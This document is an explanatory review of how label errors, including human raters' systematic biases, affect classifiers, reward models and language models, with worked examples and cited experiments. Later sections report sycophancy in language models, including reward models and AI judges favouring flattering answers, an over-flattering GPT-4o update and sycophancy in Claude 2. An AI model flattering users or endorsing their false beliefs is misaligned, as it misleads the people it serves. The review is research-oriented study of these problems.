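Raters may err in one direction more than the other, for instance by missing faint tumours more often than they imagine tumours that aren't there. Let a(x) be the chance that they record a true 1 as 0, and b(x) the chance that they record a true 0 as 1. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out when the better label stays in front. If a(x) + b(x) is below 1, it does so exactly when

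(a(x) − b(x)) / [(2p(x) − 1)(1 − a(x) − b(x))] < 1.

For an item whose true label is certainly 1, p(x) = 1 and the condition reduces to a(x) < ½, the same threshold as before. For an ambiguous item, a smaller chance of error is enough to change the model's prediction. For example, a model trained on the spam raters' labels lets through emails that have a 60% chance of being spam.

Errors that mostly favour one label can also help. Cannings and colleagues proved that wrong labels sometimes improve a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item by a vote among similar ones. Suppose p, the chance that the true label is 1, is 0.6, and raters record every true 1 correctly but record 90% of true 0s as 1. Then q, the chance that the recorded label is 1, is 0.96, and a handful of labels is enough to identify 1 as the better choice. It would take many more labels if they were all correct.

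In general, though, a learner that sees only recorded labels can't distinguish helpful errors from harmful ones. Im and Grigas (2023) quantified this with a lower bound in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. If we know only that a(x) + b(x) never exceeds some ρ below 1, then for any learning method there is a case where its expected error rate is at least ρ/16 above the best possible, however many noisy labels it gets.

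Im and Grigas's proof compares two possible worlds. For ρ = 0.4, one kind of item truly has label 1 in 62.5% of cases in the first world and 37.5% in the second. Raters mislabel a fifth of the true 1s in the first world and a fifth of the true 0s in the second, so half of the recorded labels are 1 in both. The learner sees the same data either way and has to guess, and a wrong guess lowers accuracy on those items by 25 percentage points. The proof also includes items whose true label is certain. Such items help to estimate error rates when these are the same for a whole class, but they don't help here, because their error rates can't be used to infer the rates on other items.

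Im and Grigas also proved that ordinary training, with no correction for noise, has an excess error of at most 3ρ plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. They call this training optimal because the upper and lower limits on excess error are both proportional to ρ. But the upper limit is 48 times the lower one. For ρ above one third, it exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out, which makes the impossibility result the stronger of the two.

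The same ambiguity affects questions with a definite answer. Suppose 40% of raters answer yes to a hard question. The correct answer may be yes, with 60% of raters wrong, or no, with 40% wrong. Both possibilities satisfy the condition a(x) + b(x) < 1, which is meant to keep the labels informative, because only a(x) matters when the answer is certainly yes. The hard items in the worked example satisfy it with a(x) = 0.6 and b(x) = 0.

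Outside knowledge about the raters can settle some of these cases. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, showed that if raters have at most a 20% chance of recording a true 0 as a 1 on any item, then an item with more than 60% recorded 1s is more likely to be a 1 than a 0. Settling items with a more even split requires some correct labels.

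### What a given error rate can do

Zhu and colleagues measure the damage for each item with what they call relative signal strength. For two classes, it is the recorded lead q(x) − ½ divided by the true lead p(x) − ½, or zero if the two have opposite signs. When the chance of a flip depends only on the item, the strength is 1 − 2r(x) if r(x) is below the threshold and zero if it is above. In the worked example, the strength is 0.8 for easy items and zero for hard ones.

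Zhu and colleagues proved that if the strength exceeds κ on all but a share ε of the items, ordinary training ends with an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data and grows with 1/κ. They also proved that with K classes no method can guarantee an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K. In the example ε is 20%, so ordinary training loses at most 20 points, and it does lose all 20. No method can guarantee a loss of fewer than 10. Given only a list of the hard items, a learner could reach 10 points by tossing a coin on each. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal. Their conclusion applies to the worst case and reflects how little information the labels give about their own errors.

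They also identified exactly when errors leave the best classifier unchanged:

- If every item has a definite true label, raters must choose that label more often than any other single label, on every item. With two classes this is the one-half threshold. With more classes, the right label can lose to a wrong one that only a minority of raters choose, for instance if 45% give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one.
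- If the guarantee has to hold however ambiguous the items are, errors on each item must spread evenly over the wrong labels, and the error rate must stay below (K − 1)/K. The rate may differ between items. For two classes this is the condition of Menon and colleagues, which therefore can't be relaxed without knowing something about the items.

Human labels can come close to meeting the first condition even when many are wrong. In the noisiest set of human labels that Zhu and colleagues used for the CIFAR-10 photographs, 40% were wrong. They compared a linear classifier trained on those labels with one trained on the true labels, both using features from an image model that had learned without labels. From this comparison, they estimate that the signal vanishes on at most 4% of the images. The classifier trained on the noisy labels was 95.7% accurate. The 4% estimate may be too low, because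 a linear classifier can miss finer patterns in the raters' errors.

Errors can be much more harmful when they are concentrated on certain items. With two labels and definite answers, a learner is misled about an item when slightly more than half of its labels are wrong. An overall error rate of 20% can therefore mislead the learner on anything from none of the items to almost 40% of them. Diochnos gives an example with deliberate sabotage. The items are strings of 0s and 1s, and the true label depends only on how many 1s a string contains. An adversary picks some of those counts and flips just over half of the labels for each. A learner that minimises conflicts with the labels then gets every string with those counts wrong, so corrupting slightly more than ε/2 of the labels is enough to cause an error rate of at least ε. A misconception shared by raters concentrates their errors in a similar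 way, though not deliberately.

The effect of label errors also depends on which items are mislabeled. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that the most harmful errors occur on items whose true class is clearest from their features, when the label is replaced with the second most likely class. Predicting the less likely of two classes lowers expected accuracy on an item by 10 points when their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, but by 100 points when they are 1 and 0. In the paper's simulations with clusters of points, such errors significantly lowered a neural network's accuracy even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The simulations were designed to test a worst case. Raters who are merely unsure would tend to make errors near the boundary between classes, where errors reduce accuracy less.

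### Why validation on human labels can reward error

A developer without true labels usually compares models on held-out items that people have labelled. In the worked example, a model that is always right matches a label whenever the rater was right, so it scores 80%. The learner that is wrong on every hard item matches 90% of the labels on easy items and 60% on hard ones, so it scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, and the developer would choose it over the model that is always right.

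A larger test set makes choosing the wrong model more likely. The two models disagree only on the hard items, and if the test contains 100 of those with one label each, the wrong model scores higher about 97% of the time. Collecting several labels per test item and keeping the majority label widens the wrong model's lead.

| Raters per held-out item | Score of the truthful model | Score of the model that is wrong on hard items |
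|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 100% |

With five raters, both scores rise because voting removes most of the errors on easy items. This makes the test look better, but the wrong model's lead grows from 4 points to 7.3. The test would also penalise a learner too simple to reproduce the raters' pattern, even if its answers were more accurate.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found signs of this effect in real test sets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets and asked five crowd workers about each one they checked. In ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, fewer than three of the five workers backed the original label on 2,916 images, and on 1,428 of these a majority agreed on the algorithm's alternative. Northcutt and colleagues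 then ranked 34 existing models on those 1,428 images. NASNet-large came first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

Correcting the labels did not change the models' ranking on the whole test set, because the relabeled images made up only 2.9% of it. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if this share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels.

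The reversal on the mislabelled images is weaker evidence than it looks. A single prediction can't match both the original label and the corrected one, so a model that does well on one set tends to do badly on the other. The alternative labels also came from a ResNet-50, which favours models that make similar predictions. Northcutt and colleagues don't settle on a cause. The large models may have learned the errors from the training labels, or their developers may have tuned them on validation labels with the same errors. Correcting only the test labels also creates a mismatch with the training labels, and large models may be more sensitive to it.

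## At the same error rate, does the pattern of errors matter?

The pattern of errors does matter, often a lot. Researchers test this by making several versions of a dataset with the same share of wrong labels, varying only which items get them or which wrong label each item gets. A model tends to reproduce errors that it can predict from the item and average out the rest. Errors also do more harm when they concentrate on one wrong answer, but they can be harmless when they fall on hard items.

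### Errors that favour one wrong label

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer*, trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits with three patterns of label error. Uniform errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. Next-digit errors moved a label up by one, so a 3 could only become a 4. For look-alike errors, a second network, trained on clean labels, set the probability of each wrong digit, so a mislabeled image tended to get the label of a digit it resembled. At each of eight noise levels, the share of correct labels was the same for all three patterns.

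With 30% of the labels wrong, the network did well under all three patterns. As the error rate rose to 50%, accuracy collapsed under next-digit errors but hardly changed under uniform ones. The effect of look-alike errors was in between. This order matches the thresholds for ten classes, which are error rates of 50% if each digit's errors all go to one other digit and 90% if they are spread evenly. The networks' probabilities for each image were also close to the frequencies of its recorded labels, as Xie and colleagues had proved they should be for an ideal network.

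When data are limited, concentrated errors can lower accuracy even at error rates well below the 50% threshold. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a text classifier that picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. With 2,818 clean examples, it was 86.9% accurate. Replacing 20% of the labels with other options at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing 20% with a fixed partner for each option lowered it by 7.4 points. The partner was the wrong option that models trained on clean labels ranked highest. On a question with twelve options, the right label leads the most common wrong one by 78 percentage points after random replacement and by 60 after partner replacement, so the same number of examples separates them less clearly.

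Each noisy result comes from a single run, although four clean runs differed by only about 0.1 points. The partner errors were both concentrated and plausible, and Khan and Misri did not test a fixed but implausible partner. Rolnick and colleagues ran a similar test with digits and found that a likely confusion did about as much harm as an unlikely one, which suggests that concentration is the main cause.

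Actual disagreements look more like the partner errors than random ones. A language model wrote the held-out labels, and a model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of them. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, the second model chose the partner. Khan and Misri estimate that errors at this rate would lower scores by 0.1 points if they were random and by 1.3 points if they all followed the partner pattern.

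### Errors that the student can reproduce

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies *weak-to-strong training*, in which a more capable model (the *student*) learns from the labels of a less capable one (the *supervisor*). An appendix compares supervisors built to make errors the student could reproduce exactly with supervisors that made random errors at the same rate.

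The first experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions. A medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family represented each item internally as a long list of numbers. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k of these numbers. It learned from 10,000 items with true labels and then labelled 13,000 others. The student was a linear classifier that could use more of the numbers, so it could copy the supervisor exactly by giving the extra ones zero weight.

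The student mostly copied its supervisor. It was hardly more accurate, and on new items it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have shared some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues attribute the imperfect copying to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

They then flipped some of the true labels at random to match each supervisor's accuracy exactly. This time the student became much more accurate than the labels it learned from.

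A third test mixed the two kinds of error. Burns and colleagues added various amounts of random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. A student that used all the numbers ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

#### Six patterns

Burns and colleagues also compared six sets of labels with the same error rate on a range of language tasks. One set came from a real weaker model. For the other five, they started from the true labels and flipped one of the following:

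- random items
- the items with the longest prompts
- the items with the shortest prompts
- the items on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the items on which that strong model was most confidently right, as an adversarial case

A student trained on labels with errors can close part of the performance gap between its supervisor and a student trained on true labels. The share it closes, called the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), differed greatly between error patterns, even though every set of labels was equally accurate.

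The student also learned some patterns of error faster than others. With labels from a weaker model, it often improved on its supervisor at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, it learned the errors much faster. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout training and did not learn the errors.

Every pattern except the random flips is a fixed rule that a flexible enough student model would eventually learn, so in practice the patterns differ in how soon the student learns them. "Give the opposite answer if the prompt is long" is easy to learn, while a weaker model's mistakes are harder because they depend on many features of the text at once.

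In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the rule trivial by stating the supervisor's verdict in every prompt and asking for the student's opinion. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding a training term that encourages confident predictions had raised PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but in this test PGR was only 0.046 with the term, with an uncertainty of 0.108.

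Few real supervisors are this easy to copy, and in the main experiments the students usually did better than their supervisors. But Burns and colleagues warn that those students were poor at imitating weaker models, while future models may be very good at imitating people.

### Medical images

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, ran a similar comparison with naturally occurring errors. They used BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to text descriptions, to label images for smaller student networks. They trained other students on true labels with random flips at BiomedCLIP's error rate. They scored the students by AUC, the probability that a student ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

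| Images | Error rate | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue (PatchCamelyon) | 27.2% | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 20.5% | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Chest X-rays (NIH ChestX-ray14) | 28.3% | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

BiomedCLIP's errors did more harm than random flips by 0.090 to 0.111 on the first dataset and by 0.075 to 0.195 on the second. On the chest X-rays, they did less harm than random flips, by 0.027 to 0.044. Each range covers training sets that also included different numbers of expert labels.

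The tissue images give the cleanest comparison, because there are only two labels and each applies to half of the images. BiomedCLIP's AUC on them was 0.84. Students trained mostly on its labels scored between 0.841 and 0.865, whether they had 8 million parameters or 89 million, so larger students didn't avoid BiomedCLIP's errors.

Those errors could cancel the benefit of correct labels. A student trained only on 100 expert labels scored 0.868. Adding 50,000 labels with random flips raised this to 0.958, while adding 50,000 from BiomedCLIP lowered it to about 0.85. With only ten expert labels, adding BiomedCLIP's labels raised the score from 0.579 to 0.846. Labels with systematic errors can thus help a student that is less accurate than the labeller but harm one that is already more accurate.

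Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal on chest X-rays to how rare the findings are. Each X-ray has 15 labels, and most of the diseases appear in only a few percent of images. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a certain disease. Random flips at 28.3% leave about 36 of those labelled positive and add about 269 false positives, so only 12% of the positive labels are right. BiomedCLIP had classified each X-ray only as normal or abnormal, and the researchers used that result for all 15 labels. This is crude, but an abnormal X-ray is more likely to show any particular disease. With 100 expert labels, the AUC for lung consolidation was 0.752 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.534 with random flips. The label "no finding" should be negative when an X-ray is abnormal, so reusing the result there reversed the label, and a student trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUC of 0.284, far below the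 0.5 expected from guessing.

The advantage on X-rays may also depend on the size of the dataset, which had 5,000 noisy examples. Uniform flips preserve the true ranking of items, so students trained on them should overtake the others given enough data.

The comparison is less controlled on the skin and chest images than on the tissue images. BiomedCLIP's labels gave a single yes-or-no answer in place of eight skin diagnoses or 15 chest findings, so they had patterned errors and also less detail. The missing detail probably explains part of the large gap on skin lesions.

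### Errors on hard items

Raters often make most of their errors on hard items. Uy (2026, *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*) tested whether concentrating errors on hard items is enough to make them more harmful, using three datasets of measurements from tumours, banknotes and a gamma-ray telescope. A simple classifier started with 20 correct labels and requested 100 more, always for the items it was least sure about. In one condition, the chance of a wrong label rose with the item's difficulty, as estimated by a separate model, but stayed below 45%. In the other, every requested label had the same chance of being wrong, set so that the classifier received about as many wrong labels on average as in the first.

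Uy made 24 such comparisons and found no significant extra harm from errors on hard items. On the telescope data, these errors did significantly less harm than random ones in two comparisons, by 1.38 and 1.89 points of accuracy averaged over the two classes. The design doesn't show why, but the result is consistent with theory, since no item's chance of error exceeded one half and mistakes near the boundary between classes reduce accuracy only slightly.

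The matching matters here because a classifier that selects hard items for labelling will collect more wrong labels if raters struggle with those items. When Uy matched the two noise patterns only on their error rate over the whole pool, difficulty-dependent errors on the tumour data reduced the benefit of choosing uncertain items by 0.84 to 1.26 points at most noise levels. The other two datasets showed no such effect.

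### Human errors

Human errors can be both predictable and concentrated, because a confusing item can lead many raters to the same wrong answer. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) compared human errors with artificial ones on 1,827 tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech and which crowd workers had later tagged. In separate copies of the data, the researchers replaced some expert labels with the workers' wrong answers, with uniform errors, or with errors that depended only on the true label. They tested eight error levels, up to 20% of the labels.

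A language model fine-tuned on labels with artificial errors stayed accurate as the noise increased. When it was fine-tuned on labels with the more challenging human errors, its accuracy against the experts' labels fell steadily, while its accuracy on test labels with the same kind of errors seemed to rise.

When Chong and colleagues used the crowd's majority answer wherever it differed from the experts', 20.5% of the labels were wrong. The model scored 89.3% on test labels with these errors but only 82.0% on the experts' labels. Since 79.5% of the crowd's labels were right, a score of 82.0% means that training had removed few of the errors.

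Human errors aren't always this harmful. Zhu and colleagues' classifier was highly accurate even though 40% of its human labels for CIFAR-10 were wrong. One likely reason for the difference is that the tweet labels were chosen by majority vote, which leaves mostly errors that several workers shared. The tasks also differ, and some of the workers' "errors" may come from not knowing the experts' tagging conventions.

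#### Why they are hard to detect

Errors that a model learns are also hard for that model to detect. A standard method for finding errors ranks items by their loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. In the tweet data, artificial errors had high losses, but the losses of human errors varied widely and overlapped with those of correct labels.

Chong and colleagues measured the share of errors this method finds when one checks as many items as there are errors, starting with the highest losses. When 5% of the labels had errors from individual workers, the method found 31% of those errors with a simple classifier and 66% with a group of three pre-trained language models. With the crowd-majority errors, the better models helped much less, raising the share from 44% to 48%. Those errors were four times as common, so random checks would also have found a larger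 share of them.

Wrong labels get harder to detect as a model memorises its training labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image models on human labels for CIFAR-10, including the set with 40% errors, until the models reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels. The loss separated wrong labels from right ones well after two passes through the data, but its AUC had fallen to between 0.73 and 0.76 after forty. By then, checking for labels that differed from the model's prediction found at most 1% of the errors.

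Li and colleagues found that an example's gradient, the change it would make to the network's parameters, can reveal a wrong label even after the network has memorised it. The gradient shrinks as the network fits the label, but its distribution over the parameters keeps a recognisable shape. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" still activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, while the error signal comes from the label "dog", so the gradient looks like neither a typical cat's nor a typical dog's. If relabelling the photograph "cat" makes its gradient fit the cat class better, the method flags the original label as wrong.

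This approach had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels. It flagged 72% of the errors with one network and 61% with another, and at least 97% of the flagged labels were wrong. On human labels for CIFAR-100, which have the same error rate but cover a hundred classes, it flagged only 45% and 31% of the errors. The method uses the recorded labels to determine what a typical cat looks like, so it would probably work poorly on a kind of item that most raters mislabel in the same way.

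### Errors that the learner already makes

Wrong labels may also do more harm if they match the model's existing mistakes. Suppose a model gets 20% of items wrong and then trains on labels of which 20% are wrong. If the wrong labels are the same as the model's wrong answers, the labels correct none of its mistakes, whereas if they fall on other items, every item the model got wrong has a correct label.

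Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, make this argument about models that train themselves without human labels. They compared five methods on a model that answers questions about images. Four reward the model's own answers, for example when an answer matches the majority of its attempts. The fifth, SIMIT, has the model invent practice questions by choosing an answer and then generating an image to fit it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the answers each method encouraged were right.

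| Method | Wrong overall | Wrong where the model had erred | Wrong where the model had been right | Average gain on 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.0% | 61.5% | 21.7% | 0.59% |
| EMPO | 38.5% | 69.2% | 25.4% | 1.82% |
| TTRV | 35.2% | 85.0% | 5.9% | 2.07% |
| SRLM | 38.4% | 54.5% | 32.3% | 0.87% |
| SIMIT | 12.1% | 6.3% | 12.8% | 6.39% |

On one benchmark, the model often answered "unanswerable" when the image contained the answer. "Unanswerable" was the majority answer in 99.2% of TTRL's training steps, so the method mostly reinforced the mistake or taught the model nothing.

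The table only weakly supports the idea that overlap causes the harm. SIMIT had the least overlap and the largest gain, but its supervision also contained about a third as many errors. The other four methods had similar error rates, and among them TTRV had by far the most overlap and still gained the most. These four also differed in other ways, such as TTRV encouraging an answer on only a third of the questions, compared with about half for the other three. Kaya and colleagues didn't run a test that varied only the overlap while holding the error rate and training method fixed, so the idea rests mainly on the argument that a label can't correct a mistake it repeats.

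## Which errors do human raters share, and do models learn them?

Raters often miss factual errors in confident prose, prefer answers in list form, sometimes prefer answers that agree with the user, and trust a model that is usually right. Each of these habits depends on something visible in the item, so a model can learn it. The evidence that models do learn them is strongest for formatting and weaker for the other habits, because most studies measure raters and models separately and don't vary the ratings to see how the model changes. Some of these habits are not clearly mistakes, since a list may be easier to use and a user who says something true deserves agreement.

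### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether raters miss more errors when a text sounds confident. Five language models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most of the texts followed a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up online, then marked each text for errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the texts to estimate the true error rates.

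| Hidden instruction | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Texts with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in the authoritative texts as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative texts. The crowdworkers' count was 57% of the researchers' count for cautious texts and 9% for authoritative ones. The researchers' figures come from about 60 texts per instruction, so each could easily be off by 5 points, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The crowdworkers' figures come from about five times as many texts, and they fall as the tone becomes more confident.

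The systematic part of the raters' error is that they rate a false statement higher when it sounds confident. If they missed the same share of errors in every kind of text, the misses would count as random error. A model trained on their labels might still never flag a mistake, just as a model might never flag spam if its raters caught only 40% of it.

Overall scores have a similar weakness. In a separate experiment with 900 texts, one group of crowdworkers gave each text a score and another marked ten types of error. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misreported source material lowered it far less. Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters rely on what is easy to see because checking facts takes effort. They also found a halo effect. When a text was shown next to the wrong prompt, crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant but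 also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality depends on the prompt.

The evidence that models learn to sound confident from such ratings is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but good answers may simply sound confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without that kind of reinforcement learning. But the two models also differ in size, developer and training data, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

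### Length and formatting

The crowdworkers in that study also gave longer texts higher scores, up to the length at which repetition became a problem, but longer texts may contain more useful content. To hold the content fixed, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result without the feature, so both versions in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, and of three commercial language models acting as judges.

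The reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed more than half of the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for lists, so people liked the lists too.

The training data contained weaker versions of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score leads of about 0.64 for lists, which is ln(0.655/0.345), and about 0.18 for jargon. Some of the lead probably comes from better content. But if a reward model gives lists even a small bonus, it will score the list higher in nearly every pair with the same content.

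Reward models can also apply a preference in cases where people don't share it. In the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people slightly disliked what the reward model favored. This is possibly because technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real expertise, and the reward model learned to treat the terms as a sign of quality. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on additional pairs in which the exaggerated version lost, average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, which is direct evidence that training labels influence these preferences.

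Training on human ratings can weaken some preferences for style. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a small open reward model before and after training on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark which of 19 features each answer had, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the reward model's score. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points before training to 0.81 afterwards. Harmless answers scored 0.85 points lower than comparable harmful ones before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards.

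Preferring lists is reasonable if readers find them clearer, but it is an error when raters choose a response with worse content because it is formatted as a list. Comparing responses with the same content can't show how often that happens.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes when it should correct them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage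 points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

But agreeing with a user who is right is good behavior. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, and applied this grader to three datasets of human preferences. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time.

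| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often larger where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the difference was over 14 points in the first two datasets. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values, so the bias seems to depend on who rates and what they think their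 task is. The grader had to judge which moral claims were invalid, so part of the 23.4 points may come from voters disagreeing with the grader.

A reward model can learn sycophancy even from correct ratings. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will usually prefer the answer that agrees with the user because it is correct. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones may then reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model on the three datasets to test it.

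Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which ratings produce a sycophantic reward. When a prompt states a false belief, answers that agree with the user can be paired with answers that correct the user, and each pair has some log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' probabilities, it gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when these log-odds average above zero.

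The reward can favor correction even when raters lean toward agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The log-odds are 0.20 in each of the nine pairs and −2.94 in the tenth, so the average is −0.11 and the reward favors correction.

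Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions from factual benchmarks, adding a user's mistaken belief to each question. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. This doesn't prove that biased raters were the cause, since a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones may also score a fluent wrong answer higher.

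Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. If shared false beliefs matter, ratings should be more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. We can't tell from the three datasets whether this is true. In both Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data, people rated answers to their own messages, yet the preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was much stronger in Chatbot Arena.

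Language models that act as judges can be more sycophantic than people. In the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version about half of the time and commercial models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Reward models chose it about as often as people did. OpenAI also released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it in April 2025, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning, so earlier training on text and example answers probably contributed.

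### Trust in a model that is usually right

Raters who can't check an answer may trust the model that gave it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final judgment.

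GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74%, or 73% in a group that also received research suggestions from GPT-4, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without research. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong, and several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their judgments contained some information about GPT-4's errors.

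Two smaller analyses suggest the same thing. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could question it freely were right 69% of the time. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. This is consistent with people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. That strategy combines what the person and the model know, but it doesn't require anyone to detect the model's mistakes.

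These are errors rather than differences in values, because the questions have expert-verified answers. Deferring is still reasonable for someone who only wants the likelier answer. But a rater who accepts every answer produces labels that repeat the model's mistakes and so can't correct them. Recchia and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' judgments, so we don't know how much of the remaining information a reward model could extract.

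### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced it in 2021 and found that larger language models generally gave more false answers than smaller ones. Those models had learned mainly from human-written text and had not been trained on ratings of their answers. TruthfulQA shows that models can learn widespread false beliefs without training on ratings. It doesn't show whether raters share those beliefs, or whether training on their ratings would strengthen or remove the beliefs in models.

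Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, about half from TruthfulQA and a podcast and the rest from GPT-4. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained why the belief was wrong and an answer that argued convincingly for it. The crowdworkers had no internet access and had not stated the belief themselves. They mostly preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more plausible. Human ratings would thus help correct many common misconceptions, but would help least with the plausible ones.

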